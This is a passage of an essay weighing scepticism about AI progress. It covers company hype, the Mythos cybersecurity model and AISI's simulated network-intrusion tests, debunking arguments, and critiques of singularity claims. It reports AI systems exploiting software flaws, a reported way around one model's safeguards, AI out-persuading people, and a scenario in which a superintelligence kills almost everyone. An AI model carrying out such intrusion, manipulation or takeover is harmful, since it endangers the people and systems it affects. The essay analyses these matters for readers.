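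Software is a better test, since AI is especially good at it and few laws restrict its use there. *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport's survey of more than 300 developers, found that most now instruct AI agents instead of writing their own code. Adoption has been very fast, but Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

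Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) offer an explanation in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describing knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. They say AI compresses the middle layer, while the other two resist automation in ways that better models alone won't overcome. The numbers are consistent with this. By the same simple formula as for AI research, releases would rise by 30 percent once AI had taken over about 23 percent of the work. But figures from one point in time don't show that AI can't learn to decide what to build, as the "won't" in the title requires.

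### Where the thesis could fail

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens says she thinks the essay she is responding to is popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence of whether adoption is slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-authored *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting accuracy, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability isn't fixed by biology, because people also use tools, including AI. This makes their prediction harder to test, because an AI will rarely do much better than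 people who can use the same AI.

The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is only a mild case of acting against one's own interest, but it does cost the donor money.

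New companies could also get around some of the delays. An insurer with 40-year-old computer systems may need a decade to reorganise around AI, but a start-up can build itself around AI from the beginning and take the insurer's customers. The start-up would still need a licence and people's trust, so new companies would help more in advertising, where these matter less, than in medicine.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change, but they also think that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and that even self-improving AI couldn't overcome limits outside itself. Slow adoption by today's firms is weak evidence for either of those claims. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

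## How does money lead to both exaggeration and disbelief?

Most people can't test the strongest AI systems themselves, so they rely on what others tell them, and much of that comes from companies that sell AI. These companies have a reason to exaggerate, because investors and customers pay more for a powerful product. They also have a reason to play their products down, because governments are more likely to restrict powerful ones. Either can leave the public thinking that AI is weak. Playing a product down spreads doubt directly, and when people catch a company exaggerating, they learn to ignore its next claim, which may be true.

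### Exaggerating to investors and customers

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that lists the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". When he marked a problem as open, he meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained solutions to the ten problems. Weil deleted his post.

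The search was still useful because Bloom hadn't known about those papers. AI systems have since solved problems that really were open, but anyone who remembered the deleted post had good reason to doubt the first reports of those successes.

Many people already distrusted the technology industry's promises before ChatGPT appeared. In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta and promised a "metaverse", a shared virtual world in which people would work and meet. Few people used it, and the division responsible lost more than $13 billion in 2022. During the 2022 Super Bowl, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ran an advertisement that mocked people who doubt new inventions. In it, the comedian Larry David rejects the wheel, the fork, the light bulb and finally FTX. FTX went bankrupt that November, the same month that Meta laid off 11,000 people and OpenAI released ChatGPT.

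Someone who had watched all this could reasonably suspect that AI was more of the same, especially since some investors, including Andreessen's firm, had backed cryptocurrency and were now backing AI. But that record is better evidence about the promoters than about AI itself. Anyone can test a chatbot by giving it a task, which wasn't possible with a virtual world that didn't exist yet.

Some people in government share this distrust. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy discussions often treat talk of AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at the big companies pursue it as an entirely serious goal.

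### Playing AI down to regulators

Other industries have a long record of casting doubt on the dangers of their products. From the 1950s, tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. Governments had a reason to wait as long as the question seemed open, so the companies didn't have to prove that cigarettes were safe. Oil companies later did the same with climate change. ExxonMobil ran publicity campaigns that cast doubt on findings its own scientists had confirmed.

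Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, asked whether AI companies might copy this strategy. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has another aim, such as avoiding regulation. He took no side on whether superintelligence was possible. At the time, he found only hints that anyone was using doubt about superintelligence for political ends. A survey had identified 45 AGI projects, only two of which dismissed concerns about AGI's risks.

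Baum thought that if AI companies ran a campaign to spread doubt about superintelligence, it would be unusually effective. Outside experts had studied the harm from tobacco, but many of the people who understand AI best also build it. He compared this to leaving cancer research to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Many computer scientists also sincerely doubted superintelligence, so a company could quote them without paying anyone. And nobody could settle the question by experiment, because superintelligence didn't exist.

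A second financial motive affects academics more than companies. Early AI researchers made grand predictions that failed, and the British government's research council slashed its funding for the field after a critical report in 1973. Researchers who remember such cuts have a reason to dismiss talk of superintelligence, because they could lose their grants if hopes are disappointed again.

Companies have since given regulators reassuring descriptions of AI. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not "by itself" a high-risk system, in a document that TIME published in June 2023. Three weeks before TIME published it, Altman signed the public statement about extinction that Schneier also signed. The document and the statement didn't strictly contradict each other, because GPT-3 was a weak model and the statement was about future ones. But officials and the public got very different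 impressions of AI from the same company.

Andreessen's firm went further, telling a House of Lords inquiry in written evidence that recent advances had "resolved" the problem that nobody can see how AI models reach their conclusions. This was false, since even in 2025 Anthropic's researchers could explain only some of what their model did.

The industry has also begun to spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. The industry's money also supports the other side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

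This evidence shows that companies want to avoid rules and that some of them mislead lawmakers, but it doesn't show a campaign to persuade people that AI will stay weak. Leading the Future argues that America must stay ahead of China in AI, an argument that depends on AI being useful. In a 1969 memo, a tobacco executive wrote that "doubt is our product". Nobody has published a comparable document from an AI company.

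The tobacco strategy may suit AI companies poorly. A cigarette maker could boast to investors about its sales without mentioning cancer. An AI company's investors are paying for systems that can do difficult work without supervision, and regulators worry about that same ability. A company that told Congress its models were weak would have trouble selling its shares. It could more easily say that AI will be enormously powerful and perfectly safe, which is danger denial. Baum expected something similar, because he thought companies would mainly cast doubt on the risks.

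He also foresaw that a company might do the reverse and express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so escape regulation, much as polluting companies advertise their love of nature. In April 2026, Anthropic's critics accused it of using fear for commercial and political gain.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software security flaws to release to the public. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram reports the company's claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including at least one in every major browser and operating system. Anthropic also said AI could now outdo all but the most skilled humans at this work. It gave access to large companies such as Apple and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important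 software, and offered up to $100 million of free use so that they could find and fix the flaws first.

Some journalists made the claim bigger. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* describes a column in which Thomas Friedman of the New York Times interrupted his war coverage to announce that superintelligent AI was arriving early, "at least in this area". Friedman feared that if the tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group could hack any major infrastructure.

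Anthropic withheld evidence as well as the model. It reported that human contractors checked the model's severity ratings in 198 cases and agreed with 89 percent of them. But as Schneier (2026) pointed out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay written with David Lie, it didn't say how often the model raised false alarms about sound code. The essay called the announcement a "highlight reel". *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, noted that the "thousands" of flaws appeared in the launch posts but not in the 244-page technical document, and concluded that the researchers hadn't been willing to put their names to the figure.

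Some of the secrecy made sense, because publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers. But Anthropic could have published a false-alarm rate without helping them.

Sceptics reacted quickly. LeCun, who had already left Meta, called the affair "BS from self-delusion" in a post that NewsX reproduces. Marcus wrote that "we were played" in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. Sacks complained of a pattern of strong claims from AI companies, and had previously accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to shape regulation to its advantage. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman joined the criticism, although OpenAI also withheld a cybersecurity model from the public that month.

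These critics make different accusations. LeCun thought Anthropic's staff were deluding themselves, which would mean they believed what they said. If they were using fear to sell a product, they might not have believed it. Some of the critics also had something to gain, since Altman sells a competing model and LeCun's company is developing an alternative to LLMs.

Earlier cases gave the doubters some support. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because people might misuse it, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Ingram writes that Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, collected warnings from 1995 about a free program that looked for weaknesses in computer networks. One person had compared releasing it to handing a gun to a 12-year-old, but the predicted disaster never came. Ingram responded that people forget the wolf does eventually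 turn up in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

### How much is a company's word worth?

Newport concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them. A calculation with made-up numbers shows the downside of doing this.

Suppose that before the announcement you thought there was a 20 percent chance that AI had made a big jump in hacking ability. If it had, a company in Anthropic's position would say so 90 percent of the time. If it hadn't, the company would still say so 60 percent of the time, because exaggeration pays. Now imagine 100 situations like this. In 20 of them the jump is real, and the company announces it in 18. In the other 80 there has been no jump, and the company announces one in 48. So 18 of the 66 announcements are true:

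$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 27\%$$

The announcement should raise your estimate only from 20 to 27 percent. Next, somebody with nothing to sell tests the model. Suppose it would pass the test 80 percent of the time if the jump were real and 5 percent of the time if it weren't. If it passes, your estimate should rise much further:

$$\frac{0.27 \times 0.8}{0.27 \times 0.8 + 0.73 \times 0.05} \approx 86\%$$

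If you had followed Newport's advice and ignored the company, you would have started the second step at 20 percent and ended at 80. His rule therefore changes the final estimate very little once there is a good test. The company's claim is weak evidence because the company is only 1.5 times as likely to make it when it is true as when it is false, whereas the model is 16 times as likely to pass the test if the jump is real than if it is not.

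The advice does more harm when someone has to decide what to do before a test is available. Whether a bank puts the chance of a new threat at 27 percent or 20 percent, the estimate doesn't justify carrying on as usual, and the bank may want to install its security updates this week.

Counting each test only once also matters. If you heard about the same successful test from two people and treated it as two tests, your estimate would go from 20 percent to 98 percent instead of 80. Newport made this kind of mistake with evidence on the other side.

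### Did smaller models do as well?

Newport listed several people who had looked into Anthropic's claims and weren't impressed. The head of Hugging Face reported that small, cheap models recovered much of the same analysis. The security researcher Stanislav Fort found that eight existing models could all detect one of the flaws Anthropic was proudest of. Schneier wrote that nobody needed Mythos to find what it had found.

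A reader pointed out that the head of Hugging Face was only quoting Fort's experiment. Schneier's essay also relies on it, so what looked like three confirmations was largely one. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes at least one other replication, but both groups left open whether Mythos was better at turning a flaw into a working attack.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how his company, AISLE, took flaws that Anthropic had described publicly, extracted the code containing each one, and gave it to small models with some explanation of what the code was for. All eight models detected the first flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. A second, subtler flaw had been in the code for 27 years. One small model identified the full problem, while another labelled the code secure.

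Mythos had to find the flaws before anyone knew where they were. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared that task to finding a needle in a haystack, and compared AISLE's test to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that small models can find and exploit flaws unaided. He thinks a well-designed system can narrow the search for these models, and AISLE sells such a system.

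Someone on X gave one of the small models the repaired version of the first piece of code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then tested each version three times on each of six models. The models flagged the flawed code in all 18 attempts, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. AISLE published these results two days after Anthropic's announcement.

A model that labels nearly all code as flawed will miss few flaws. Suppose a program consists of 10,000 pieces of code, ten of which contain serious flaws. If a model flags all ten, along with two-thirds of the sound pieces, it will produce 6,670 reports, and only one in 667 will be correct. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, which looks much less like flawed code than repaired code does. But someone would still have to sort through the reports.

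One of the six small models, the one that had solved the subtler problem, got every attempt right. But it failed an easy exercise that a smaller model passed. Fort calls this uneven performance "jagged". A cheap model can therefore do as well as an expensive one on a particular piece of code, but you may not know in advance which model to use.

A weaker form of the claim held up. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the security executive Phil Venables describes companies that panicked because they couldn't get Mythos, then tried models they already had and were alarmed by how many flaws those models found. This supports Fort's advice to start looking with existing models, but it falls well short of showing that the whole affair was "BS".

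### What the independent tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had access to Mythos and had no product to sell. In one of its tests, a model must break into one machine after another on a simulated company network until it controls them all. AISI estimates that the first of these simulations, which has 32 steps, would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April, reported that Mythos was the first model to finish it. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded at 73 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025.

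In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table shows how often each model completed the two simulations.

| Model | First simulation | Second simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
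| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure the differences precisely, and the gap between three successes and six could be luck. But AISI's other measurements also showed improvement. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cybersecurity task a model could do was doubling every eight months. By February, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 both then did substantially better than the faster trend predicted.

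These simulations were easier than a real attack because the networks had no defenders and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Marcus had rightly made a related objection to Anthropic's own demonstration, in which an important protection was switched off. He was also right that Friedman's fears went well beyond the evidence.

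He was less right that Mythos was only "incrementally better" than earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build an attack on a known flaw. On this measure, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI explains that people who saw little difference between the two were often looking at the early version of Mythos or at tests that were too easy to separate the models.

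Newport's best number had the same weakness. He noted that Mythos scored 83.1 percent on a well-known test and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6, a gain he considered solid but not frightening. Epoch AI uses 74 percent for Opus, which would make the gain look even smaller. But Epoch AI also thinks models are close to the highest score this test allows, because some of its questions are too vague for any model to answer properly. In a test Anthropic ran itself, Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while the company's previous flagship produced two. Some of the browser's protections were off, which is a good reason not to expect 181 successful attacks on real users, but it doesn't explain why Mythos did so much better than the older model.

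Newport's claim that finding flaws wasn't a new ability was better supported. Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 found more than 500. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations did rise sharply when Mythos arrived, to 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of use at the time, so people were searching much harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools had.

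Epoch AI leaves open how much better Mythos is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy institute IAPS, instead calls the discovery of unknown flaws Mythos's most significant advance. Epoch AI's caution seems better justified, because the rise in reported flaws and the curl result could each reflect a bigger budget rather than a better model.

False alarms turned out to be less of a problem than Schneier feared. Curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare said that Mythos raised relatively few, partly because it could check a suspected flaw by trying to build an attack on it. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic should have published the false-alarm rate still stands.

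He was also right that Mythos wouldn't remain unique. GPT-5.5 matched the early version within weeks, and Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes a researcher finding new flaws with Kimi K3, a later model that anyone can download. But Mythos could still have been a jump in ability even though competitors caught up. Their catching up may make the jump more worrying, because no single company can then keep the ability away from criminals.

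Schneier's essay is more measured than the title of his video interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*. He writes that it is unclear how big an advance Mythos was, that Anthropic seems to be trying to act responsibly, and that a private company shouldn't make such decisions alone. Someone who saw only the title would probably think he considered the model harmless. Publishers also want attention, and a flat dismissal attracts more of it than a careful judgement.

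Marcus revised his view within days. After reading AISI's first results, he wrote in *Claude Mythos, evaluated* that the model was nowhere near as scary as Friedman had suggested, but "really does arm attackers" more than its predecessors did. LeCun's verdict was the least accurate, because although Anthropic's staff may have been carried away, the ability they described was largely real.

### Did the alarm pay?

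The critics could still be right that Anthropic used fear to sell its products, even though the model was strong, because a true claim can also be an advertisement. Withholding Mythos cost the company sales, which counts somewhat against this, but Anthropic could afford to lose them. *Against Credulous AI Hype* quotes a passage saying that the company's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the three months before the announcement. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to offer the model to everyone, and the publicity could have attracted customers to its other models.

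The alarm may also have hurt Anthropic. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two newly released successors, and Anthropic shut off access to both. Techdirt, the technology blog where Masnick and Gellis write about Mythos, reported that the government acted after a tip from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, about a way around the models' safeguards. Officials might have done the same without Anthropic's warnings in April, but after two months of telling them that models like these were dangerous, the company was in a poor position to argue that they weren't.

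## Does having a motive for a belief make the belief wrong?

Anthropic may well have profited from its alarm about Mythos, but that doesn't affect how well the model could break into computers. Philosophers call rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from the "genetic fallacy". Coelho and colleagues compared people's attitudes to AI using correlation, an idea developed by Francis Galton, who also coined the word "eugenics". Galton's hopes of breeding better people don't make the statistics wrong.

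The literary scholar C. S. Lewis made fun of a common version of this fallacy in a 1941 essay. He invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, whose father remarks that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. "Oh you say that because you are a man," the boy's mother replies. Bulver grows up assuming that his opponents are wrong and explaining how they came to be wrong, instead of refuting them. Lewis called this habit Bulverism. He wrote that if someone claims to have a large bank balance and you suspect wishful thinking, you have to do the sum yourself to find out, because studying the person's mind won't tell you.

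People arguing about AI often explain why someone holds a belief without checking whether it is true. In *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, May suggests that intellectuals condemn AI because it threatens to make their skills less valuable and because they are angry with the technology companies, so they use whatever argument is available, good or bad. That may be true of many of them, but Bender and Koller's octopus argument is equally strong whether or not the person repeating it is afraid of AI.

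People who believe AI will become very powerful get the same treatment. In October 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #189* that opponents of the growing alarm about AI relied mainly on personal attacks. Their main target was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI safety.

Scott Alexander made a similar complaint in September about the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, saying he had mostly claimed, or promoted others who claimed, that people fear AI because they are male, or that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, denied calling Alexander names and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and impugn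 his honour afterwards, which is the order Lewis recommended. Alexander had once given better advice, which Stafforini reproduces in *Steven Pinker*. He told readers to stop asking whether they respected Pinker and to treat him as a "black box" that produces arguments for them to evaluate.

### When an explanation does count against a belief

Sometimes the cause of a belief is a reason to give it up. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who has believed this for years and then discovers that somebody once slipped them the pill should stop relying on the belief until they have checked it.

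This is a debunking argument. Philosophers debate them mostly in ethics, where some think evolution gave people moral beliefs that helped their ancestors survive, whether or not the beliefs were true. Guy Kahane (2011) set out the general form in two premises. The first is a claim about what caused the belief, and the second is that this cause doesn't track the truth, so it would have produced the belief even if the belief were false. The belief is then unjustified unless independent evidence supports it. For example, a good history book would be enough to restore your belief about Waterloo.

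Napoleon did lose, so a debunking argument can succeed against a true belief, and it never shows that the opposite is true. As with Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, someone's belief is evidence for a claim only if the person is more likely to hold it when the claim is true than when it is false. If the person would have believed it just as readily had it been false, you should keep the estimate you had before you heard what they thought. Suppose you put the chance of superintelligence by 2040 at one in five, and an engineer with a fortune in AI shares tells you it is certain. If you learn that the shares are the only reason he thinks so, you should return to one in five, not drop to zero.

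A motive is rarely the only reason someone holds a belief. An engineer may own shares in an AI company and also have seen its newest models, so his belief that AI will become very powerful is still some evidence that it will.

A motive also matters much less when someone gives an argument you can check. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* gives the example of Peter Thiel, an investor in AI companies who warned that rules made in fear could do more harm than the technology. His investments make him easy to dismiss, but governments have gone too far out of fear before, and anyone can examine that history without trusting him.

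The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because arguments usually contain facts that the listener can't check. When Anthropic reasoned from "thousands of flaws" to the need for secrecy, people outside the company could follow the logic but had to take its word for the number. People with a motive may also leave out evidence that doesn't suit them. So it is reasonable to look harder for missing evidence when the speaker has something to gain, as long as you would accept the argument if you found nothing missing.

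### Is belief in superintelligence a religion?

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, offers several explanations for belief in superintelligence, including a longing for immortality and omnipotence. He repeats a joke that calls the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". Both stories do promise a sudden event after which believers may live forever. A LessWrong contributor noticed the resemblance at 17, writing in a 2005 diary that dreams of a technological utopia were much like stories of salvation, only more plausible. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, the same person later called this the wrong way to think about the singularity. If AI really can improve itself explosively, people need accurate concepts to predict and control it, even if those concepts resemble older stories.

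The history of failed prophecies is a better argument, because it suggests that people believe in the end of the world too easily. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier reasons to expect the collapse of civilisation. But the list was bound to contain only failures, because nobody would have been left to record a prediction that came true. It also includes nuclear war, which remains a real danger. The essay says each prediction has its own reasoning, which should be judged separately from the trend. It also finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the first Industrial Revolution, even though Christianity was then far stronger in Europe. Religious longing therefore can't fully explain a fear that appeared much later.

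The AI expert Jerry Kaplan thinks AI may already be close to AGI, but in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he calls the danger of extinction a "made-up risk" that exists mainly because of science fiction. But fiction can also give people true ideas. The physicist Leo Szilard read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells in 1932 and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the next year.

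### Status and money

Believers may also enjoy feeling important. Ball says that the industry has built a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the danger flatters these men because it proves their genius. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer suggests distrusting the impulse to think we live in the most important time in history.

That is good advice for someone who has only the impulse to go on. But the wish to feel important doesn't explain why people changed their minds when they did. People presumably liked feeling important as much in 2015 as in 2023, yet Hinton and Bengio moved their predicted dates earlier only after they saw what the new models could do. Concern for status gave Bengio a reason to reject the belief, because it made his life's work look dangerous.

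Money explains some believers' views better than others'. Grba says that the study of existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, gained funding from the technology sector in the first two decades of this century. A researcher paid to study a danger has a reason to keep believing in it. However, funding evidently didn't dictate the conclusion of David Thorstad, a sharp critic of the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. He developed his criticism at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which effective altruist donors funded.

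Company employees often lose money by speaking out. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was developing chips to make AI faster. Mowshowitz also says that AI companies discourage current employees from talking about extinction, which would make little sense if the warnings were advertising. This is strong evidence against the charge that the warnings are marketing, but weaker evidence against the charge that the employees persuaded one another.

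Financial interest seems to shape what executives believe about particular companies. New Humanist describes AI leaders who appear confident that their own superintelligence will save humanity and that a rival's will destroy it. In 2016 Elon Musk warned that Google DeepMind might create an AI dictatorship, and he now says people can trust his own company to build superintelligence. These judgements can't all be right, and financial interest is a likely cause of them. But the rivals are disagreeing about who should build superintelligence, and they agree that it can be built.

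### A closed community?

Newport gives a more detailed history in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a response to a 2025 interview in which Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why superintelligence would kill everyone without first explaining how anybody could build it. Newport compares this to lecturing on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus before anyone knows how to clone one. He traces the omission to the rationalists, a loose community that tries to apply careful reasoning to everything, including unlikely catastrophes. He says they spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence existed, then began asking what would happen *when* it did after ChatGPT came out, because this made them "the potential saviors of humanity".

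Newport also gives a reason to doubt the belief itself, so this isn't pure Bulverism. He says nobody knows how to make AI capable enough to build better AI. But one interview is weak evidence that believers have no case. Yudkowsky published a long technical report in 2013 on whether an AI's improvements to itself could keep leading to further improvements.

Newport's account also weakens his own explanation. He says the rationalists became more confident after ChatGPT appeared. If they did so because of new evidence, then what caused their belief was at least partly sensitive to the truth, and a debunking argument requires a cause that isn't. They may have overreacted, but we can only find out by looking at what ChatGPT showed.

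A reader who identified himself as a safety researcher raised another objection in the comments. Like Newport, he doubted that LLMs would lead to superintelligence. But human brains work by some method, and he gave even odds that researchers would find it within 20 years. If thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, he wrote, people certainly should give talks about fences. Another reader answered that mind-reading must also be physically possible, but nobody expects it soon. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats "possible" as "near", though the researcher had not done so.

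The most ambitious account of the community is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them hope that technology will transform or replace humanity. Gebru and Torres trace the movements to the eugenics of the early 20th century and argue that this tradition drives the race to build AGI.

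They are right that the movements shared people and money with the AI companies. DeepMind's founders, for instance, approached Thiel for investment around a conference on the singularity that Yudkowsky's institute ran. The belief may have helped bring powerful AI nearer, which is not a good reason to think it false. The history also can't explain why Turing was writing about machines that might surpass us before most of these movements existed, or why researchers who joined none of them share the belief.

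Gebru and Torres also make a safety argument that doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. They say engineers can't properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list the conditions under which it has to work.

The community's size can mislead even if the community isn't wrong. If ten thousand people all learned about superintelligence from the same few essays, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had each reached the view independently. The same is true of professors who all learned from one article that AI is a stochastic parrot.

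### Williams: the direction is right but the speed is doubtful

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) tries to describe doubt that takes the evidence seriously. He questions a view that combines three predictions: AI will do most of the work of improving AI within a few years, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will then transform the world very fast, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into ten years.

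Williams says a responsible sceptic can't call today's systems fancy autocomplete, confidently announce that progress is about to stop, or assume that the human mind has an ingredient no machine could copy. The sceptic also has to account for how surprisingly well Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario about AI up to 2026 has held up. Williams also says others have independently verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Common Dreams had called unverified.

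His first reason for doubt is that extreme changes are rare, so a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. He accepts that current AI is capable and that superintelligence is possible, but he doubts that it is near or that it would change the world as quickly as believers expect. He does not rule out the danger, because he concedes that none of the reasons for doubt he knows of is decisive.

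People can reasonably start from very different priors. Suppose one person gives the three predictions a 1 percent chance and another gives them 10 percent, and both then see evidence that is 20 times as likely if the predictions are true. The first should now give them about 17 percent and the second 69 percent, even though they agree about the evidence. Which prior seems reasonable depends on what you compare the predictions with, and Williams's principle doesn't provide a way to choose the comparison. If you compare them with other claims that society will be transformed within a few years, 1 percent looks generous, but if you compare them with recent claims that AI would soon pass some test it was failing, 10 percent looks low.

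His conclusion also supports much of what believers argue. If they are right about where AI is heading and wrong only about how fast, governments still have to prepare, but they have more time to do it.

### Thorstad: self-improvement runs into diminishing returns

Thorstad gives a more specific reason to expect slower progress. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he criticises the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This requires growth that keeps accelerating for a long time, and he gives five reasons to doubt it:

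- Such an unusual claim needs strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- The slowest part of the process can hold up all the rest.
- Machines need energy, materials and factories, which are limited.
- Intelligence may grow much more slowly than what goes into it. In chess and weather forecasting, for instance, computing power has had to grow exponentially to bring steady improvement.

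Thorstad then argues that the best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, don't overcome these doubts. Chalmers's argument, for example, depends on each gain in intelligence producing at least a proportional gain in the ability to design the next system, which Thorstad thinks nobody has shown.

Thorstad mainly argues against the third of the five claims, that superintelligence is near, by rebutting one popular reason for believing it. He doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible, and AI could still reach it gradually.

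The best objection comes from a statistic that people often use to show that ideas are getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, but by the end this took roughly 18 times as much research effort each year. That sounds like a severe slowdown. Over the same period, however, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Research effort therefore had to grow by only about 15 percent per doubling to keep the pace steady:

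$$18^{1/21} \approx 1.15$$

Suppose AI did all the research, and each doubling let companies run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort would grow by 100 percent when 15 percent was enough, so progress would accelerate. An explosion can therefore happen even if good ideas become harder to find, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty.

Thorstad's other reasons still count against this. Chip factories take years to build, and twice as many AI researchers may get much less than twice as much done if they are all waiting for the same experiment. People can measure how far these limits slow AI research, and the first measurements are coming in. In September Anthropic hadn't found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. According to Williams, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since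 October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI. This is evidence for the feedback that Thorstad doubted, but a single doubling of the pace is much less than the sustained acceleration he was criticising.

### Pinker: intelligence is neither one quantity nor a will to power

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) criticizes a more dramatic prediction. He begins with one ending of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

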